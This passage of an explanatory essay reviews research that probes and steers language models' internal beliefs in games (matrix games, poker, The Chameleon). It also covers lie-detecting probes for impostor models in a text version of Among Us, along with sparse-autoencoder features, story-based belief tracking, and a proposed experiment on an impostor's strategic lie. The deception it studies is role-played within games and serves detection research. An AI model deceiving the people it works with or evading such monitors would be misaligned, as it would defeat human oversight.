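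The third game is The Chameleon, in which four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know the secret word, but the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if it avoids being caught or, once caught, guesses the secret word.

The researchers trained probes on the model's activations just before it chose its action, and tested them on a held-out 20% of the data. They also asked the model about the same hidden facts in words, which they call a verbal probe. The internal probes were more accurate than the verbal answers for four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's action probabilities, the equilibrium of the matrix game, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity.

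Sobotka and colleagues got a poor result only for the secret word, which they attribute to their method. For this fact, they measured how closely the activations aligned with the model's own numerical code for each candidate word, instead of training an ordinary probe.

The internal probes had one advantage in this comparison, because they were trained on roughly 760 to 2,600 games with the answers supplied, while the models answered without such training. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the probes learned about these games, rather than from information that the models contained but did not report.

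Sobotka and colleagues ran the raw-input control on Llama's matrix games. A linear predictor that saw only the payoffs and past actions predicted the opponent's action probabilities, which are easy to estimate by counting, almost as well as the internal probe. It predicted the equilibrium and the opponent's type no better than chance, while the internal probe scored well above chance on both. No linear formula can calculate either from the raw inputs, so the network must have transformed the inputs. A stricter control would probe the same network with random weights, because even untrained layers can mix inputs into combinations that a linear probe can use.

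Another check measured how much training the probes needed by counting the bits required to communicate which of two types each opponent was, using a probe trained only on earlier examples. This takes one bit per opponent without a probe, but the probes reduced it to about 0.54 bits for Llama and 0.83 for gpt-oss, each at its best layer. A probe that had to memorise its answers would have saved few bits.

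The probes became less accurate when the model had to combine several inferences. With the larger models, the probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the types differed only in how often they played A. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type played differently in red and blue rounds. It was about as low or lower, sometimes almost at chance, when the model had to work out each type's strategy from its payoffs. Accuracy declined in the same way with a more flexible probe, so the original probes' linearity was probably not the main cause.

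### Updating over many rounds

Belief tracking also requires changing an estimate by the right amount when new evidence arrives. In one of the example games, the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. After an A, Bayes' rule changes the log-odds of the first type over the second by ln(0.28/0.63) = −0.81. After a B, it changes them by ln(0.72/0.37) = 0.67. If b_t(1) and b_t(2) are the model's probabilities for the two types after round t, the actual change is

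ln(b_t(1) / b_t(2)) − ln(b_{t−1}(1) / b_{t−1}(2))

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over many games, between the actual changes in a model's beliefs and the changes that Bayes' rule predicts. A model whose beliefs always moved half as far as the rule predicts would still have a correlation of 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line relating actual to predicted changes, which would be 0.5 for such a model.

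In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the verbal ones. The coherence of the internal beliefs then fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games and by turn 3 of poker and The Chameleon. In Llama's matrix games, the slope started near 1 and later fell below 1, meaning the beliefs changed less than Bayes' rule requires.

A model could produce this pattern with a simple heuristic, such as tracking the share of rounds in which the opponent played A. Another A can raise that share by as much as 1/2 in the second round but by at most 1/10 in the tenth, whereas Bayes' rule gives each A the same weight in every round. The results for poker and The Chameleon should be interpreted more cautiously. The opponents in those games have no fixed action probabilities, so Sobotka and colleagues used the models' own predictions of what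 a player would do with each card or role. The coefficient therefore measures whether a model is consistent with itself, even if its picture of the other players is wrong.

### From the decoded belief to the action

To test whether a decoded belief affects play, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations. In poker, for example, they steered a model's decoded belief towards its opponent holding a higher card. They then counted how often steering moved the model's choices closer to those it made when the opponent really held such a card and had bet accordingly. By chance, this would happen half the time.

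Steering succeeded in about 70% of the matrix games, but success means only that the choices moved in the right direction, and some of the movements may have been tiny. Steering did no better than chance for gpt-oss in poker or for the models in The Chameleon, where the steering vector came from the same method that failed to identify the secret word. With 200 trials in each of these two games, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a small effect is still possible.

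Sobotka and colleagues also analyzed the matrix games without steering. They calculated which action would earn the most if the decoded belief were true, then checked whether that action or the model's own play had the higher expected payoff against the real opponent. The calculated action did better in about 95% of games. For Llama, it achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, equivalent to choosing the better action about 67% of the time in every game.

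The 95% figure overstates how uniform the failure is. A model that chose the better action with 99% probability would still earn slightly less than a rule that always chose it, so that game would count towards the 95%. Also, because the payoffs here were independent random numbers, in half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In one printed example, B earns at least 7.9 points and A earns at most 4.4. A model that plays A in such a game is making a mistake, but not by ignoring a belief about its opponent.

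Some of the mistakes came from a preference for one letter over another. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best. It still preferred A when B was listed first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but did not consistently earn them more points.

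Newer models may be better at acting on their beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues could not access GPT-5.4 mini's internal states, so they used the beliefs it stated. Acting on those beliefs would have earned it more than its actual choices did in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

### Good actions without a readable type

When the prompts for all three definitions of an opponent's type stated the payoffs, the larger models chose the best action most often in the condition where they had to derive each type's strategy from its payoffs. Llama chose the best action there 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%. The most surprising result is that their probes were worst at identifying the type in this same condition.

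Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models based their choices directly on past actions and payoffs, without first identifying the opponent's type. A player who has seen the opponent choose A in most rounds can pick the action with the highest payoff against A. This would be a behavioural heuristic, and a player using it would do well without forming the belief about the opponent that the game seems to require. They also suggest, as an alternative, that the lists of possible strategies in the other two conditions misled the models, but they tested neither explanation.

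The scoring could have produced the high rates. The opponents in this condition play the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. If that equilibrium mixes both actions, the other player can expect the same score from either action, as happens with the optimal bluffing rate in Kuhn poker. In the printed example, the first type should play A about 51% of the time, and the model would then average about 6.4 points with either action. If many of the games were like this, the supposed best response would depend on rounding or on how the scoring program breaks ties, and a model that prefers A might match it by accident. Removing the ties would show how much of the result remains.

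### Facts about opponents and beliefs of opponents

All these probes read state beliefs, meaning what the model's activations contain about a card, a strategy or a role, rather than about what another player thinks.

| Game | What the probes read | Attributed belief that they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix games | How the opponent plays, the opponent's type, the equilibrium | How the opponent expects the model to play |
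| Poker | The opponent's card | Which card the opponent thinks the model holds |
| The Chameleon | The secret word, the chameleon's identity | Whom each of the other players suspects |

A poker bluff works by making the opponent overestimate a hand, so a bluffer needs to attribute a belief about that hand to the opponent. The study did not test for attributed beliefs, so its weak steering effects do not show that such beliefs are equally weak.

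Sobotka and colleagues trained their probes to predict the truth, because a game provides a correct answer for every hidden fact. A probe for Blue's belief instead needs labels that record what Blue believes, even when Blue is wrong. Researchers could get these labels in The Chameleon by asking each player privately whom it suspects.

### A lie detector for Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used probes to detect deception in their text version of Among Us. They trained the probes on activations from the middle layer of Microsoft's Phi-4, using four datasets. One contained game records, and the other three contrasted honest answers with dishonest ones, or true answers with false ones. GPT-4o-mini scored each action in the game records for lying and deception.

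The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on contrasting examples from earlier research, with no data from the game, reached 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

The deception labels were closely tied to the impostor role, so a probe that recognised impostors would also have scored well. The AUROC was 1.0 when the input included the system prompt, which tells an impostor its role. The probe still reached 0.984 when given only what players said at meetings. For all kinds of action, most of which involve no speech, it reached only 0.653 from the action alone and 0.948 when also given the player's written reasoning. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the probes may work for uninteresting reasons, such as picking up words associated with each role. The probes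 also reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". Comparing impostors' lies with their own honest statements would remove the difference in roles.

They also tried sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into many separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. In Llama 3.3 70B, a feature for promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, and one for deceptive acts reached 0.851. Steering with the best features did not make impostors more honest. Small changes left their behavior as it was, and large ones made their text incoherent.

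Another of their results suggests one reason a feature can detect deception without controlling it. Probes trained on smaller samples of the same data pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Many directions can therefore separate the same examples, and the later layers may not use the one a probe finds.

Even a perfect lie detector would not show whether an impostor tracks other players' beliefs. It would flag both the Red that estimates what Blue knows and the Red that follows the room rule, because both lie.

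### Other people's beliefs in stories

Research on stories comes closer to studying attributed beliefs. In an early study, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor would believe it.

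| Statement | Noor | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | saw the swap | yes | yes |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | saw the swap | no | no |
| The pitcher contains almond milk | missed the swap | yes | no |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | missed the swap | no | yes |

The third column depends only on the statement, while the fourth depends on the combination of the statement and what Noor saw. No weighted sum of those two cues can predict the fourth column, so a linear probe can predict it only if the network has already combined them.

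Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most probes could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy.

They then steered the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what the character believed. The table gives the model's accuracy when the character's belief was true, when it was false, and on both versions of the same story.

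| Steering of Mistral-7B | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The probe for the character's belief alone could read that belief from the model's internal states, but steering with it barely changed the answers. Steering with the last direction worked, and it also raised accuracy on false-belief questions about what the character would do next from 30% to 40%. It partly pushes the model towards answers that conflict with reality, which helps with false beliefs and hurts with true ones. That bias alone would not explain why Mistral answered both versions correctly so much more often. It might explain most of the effect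 in another model, DeepSeek-7B, where accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, while the share of questions answered correctly in both versions barely changed (37% and 38%).

These representations may also be fragile. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's representation of someone else's belief can change with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording should not matter. Its representation of the actual facts is more stable.

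### Copying activations between stories

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined the steps a model takes to reach such an answer. They ran a model on two related stories and copied some of its activations from one run into the other. If the answer changed as their theory predicted, those activations carried the information the theory assigned to them. Copied activations come from a real run, so they are less likely than a large steering vector to make the network produce nonsense.

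Suppose that in the first story Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes is in her container. The correct answer is coffee. In the second story, Carla comes first and pours tea. When the researchers copied late-layer activations at the last token from Llama-3-70B's run on the second story into its run on the first, the answer became "tea", so those layers already held the answer itself. When they copied from somewhat earlier layers, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Those layers seem to hold a pointer to the first drink mentioned, which in the first story is beer.

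Other stories state whether one character can see what the other does. If Bob cannot see Carla, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes about her drink. When Prakash and colleagues copied in the activations of the sentence about visibility from a story in which one character could see the other, the model named the drink instead. In later layers, this worked only if they also copied the activations of the question and the answer, which suggests that the model refers back to the sentence about visibility when it processes the question.

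This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing a record of who could see whom changed the answer about a belief. But the record closely resembles Apperly and Butterfill's registrations, since it links a character, an object and a state, and adds who could observe whom. The model also seems to work out the answer only when asked. An impostor that nobody questions might store everything it needs to work out Blue's belief, yet speak without ever working it out.

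Each of these experiments used 80 stories about which the model had answered questions correctly. The stories specify who can observe whom, characters who miss an event are mostly unaware of it rather than holding a false belief about it, and the model answers a direct question about belief. In the game, an impostor has to notice for itself what Blue saw, recognise that it matters and choose a lie. The models Ackerman tested could often describe a belief without acting on it, so a mechanism found in stories may have little influence on play.

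### Altering Blue's belief and listening to Red

A stronger test would combine probes trained on other players' beliefs with an actual lie. Red's role is a poor subject for the test because Red's belief about its own guilt matches the truth. The body's location is a better subject because Red can be wrong about it. Suppose Red left the body in the storage room, and a conveyor belt then carried it unnoticed to the engine room. Blue has read a faulty alarm that places the body in the medical bay, and Red saw Blue read it. Red wants to frame someone, and Blue will most readily suspect whoever was near where Blue thinks the body is.

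| Whose view | Location of the body | Player who was there |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | engine room | Green |
| Red's own view | storage room | Yellow |
| Blue's belief | medical bay | White |

If Red speaks only to Blue, it should accuse White. The experimenter would build many such scenes with the rooms and players shuffled, and train a probe on Red's activations to predict where Blue thinks the body is. The experimenter would get each label by privately asking a copy of Blue. The probe should then work in new games where Blue was misled in other ways, such as by White's testimony, and outperform a predictor given only the raw cues.

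Next, the experimenter would change Blue's decoded belief from the medical bay to the storage room just before Red speaks. If Red uses that belief, it should now accuse Yellow. Several checks would make the result easier to interpret:

- A random change of the same size should not have this effect.
- Red should still go to the storage room if it wants to find the body, because its own view should not have changed.
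- If Green still thinks the body is in the medical bay, Red should still accuse White when it speaks to Green alone.

Without the last two checks, the experimenter might only have changed where Red thinks the body is. Red would then accuse Yellow without considering Blue.

A failure would be harder to interpret. The probe may have found a direction that Red's network does not use, as may have happened in Among Us, or the network may store the belief in several places and restore it after the change. Copying activations from a matched game, as Prakash and colleagues did with stories, would reduce the first problem.

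Even after a success, a sceptic could argue that the change altered Red's record that Blue read the alarm, rather than Red's estimate of Blue's belief. To test this, the experimenter could copy activations from a game in which White told Blue that the body was in the storage room into the game with the alarm. If the copied state made Red accuse Yellow, and the same method worked for many different pairs of cues, Red would seem to have one internal state for what Blue believes, however Blue came to believe it. Such a common state is expected under Halina's argument for varied tests, but not if Red follows a list of separate cue rules. Someone who shares Andrews's doubts could still describe that state as a prediction of whom Blue will accuse. The experimenter would therefore include scenes in which Blue has the same belief but a different reason to act, such as wanting to protect White, and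 check that the probe's reading stays the same while Red's lie changes.
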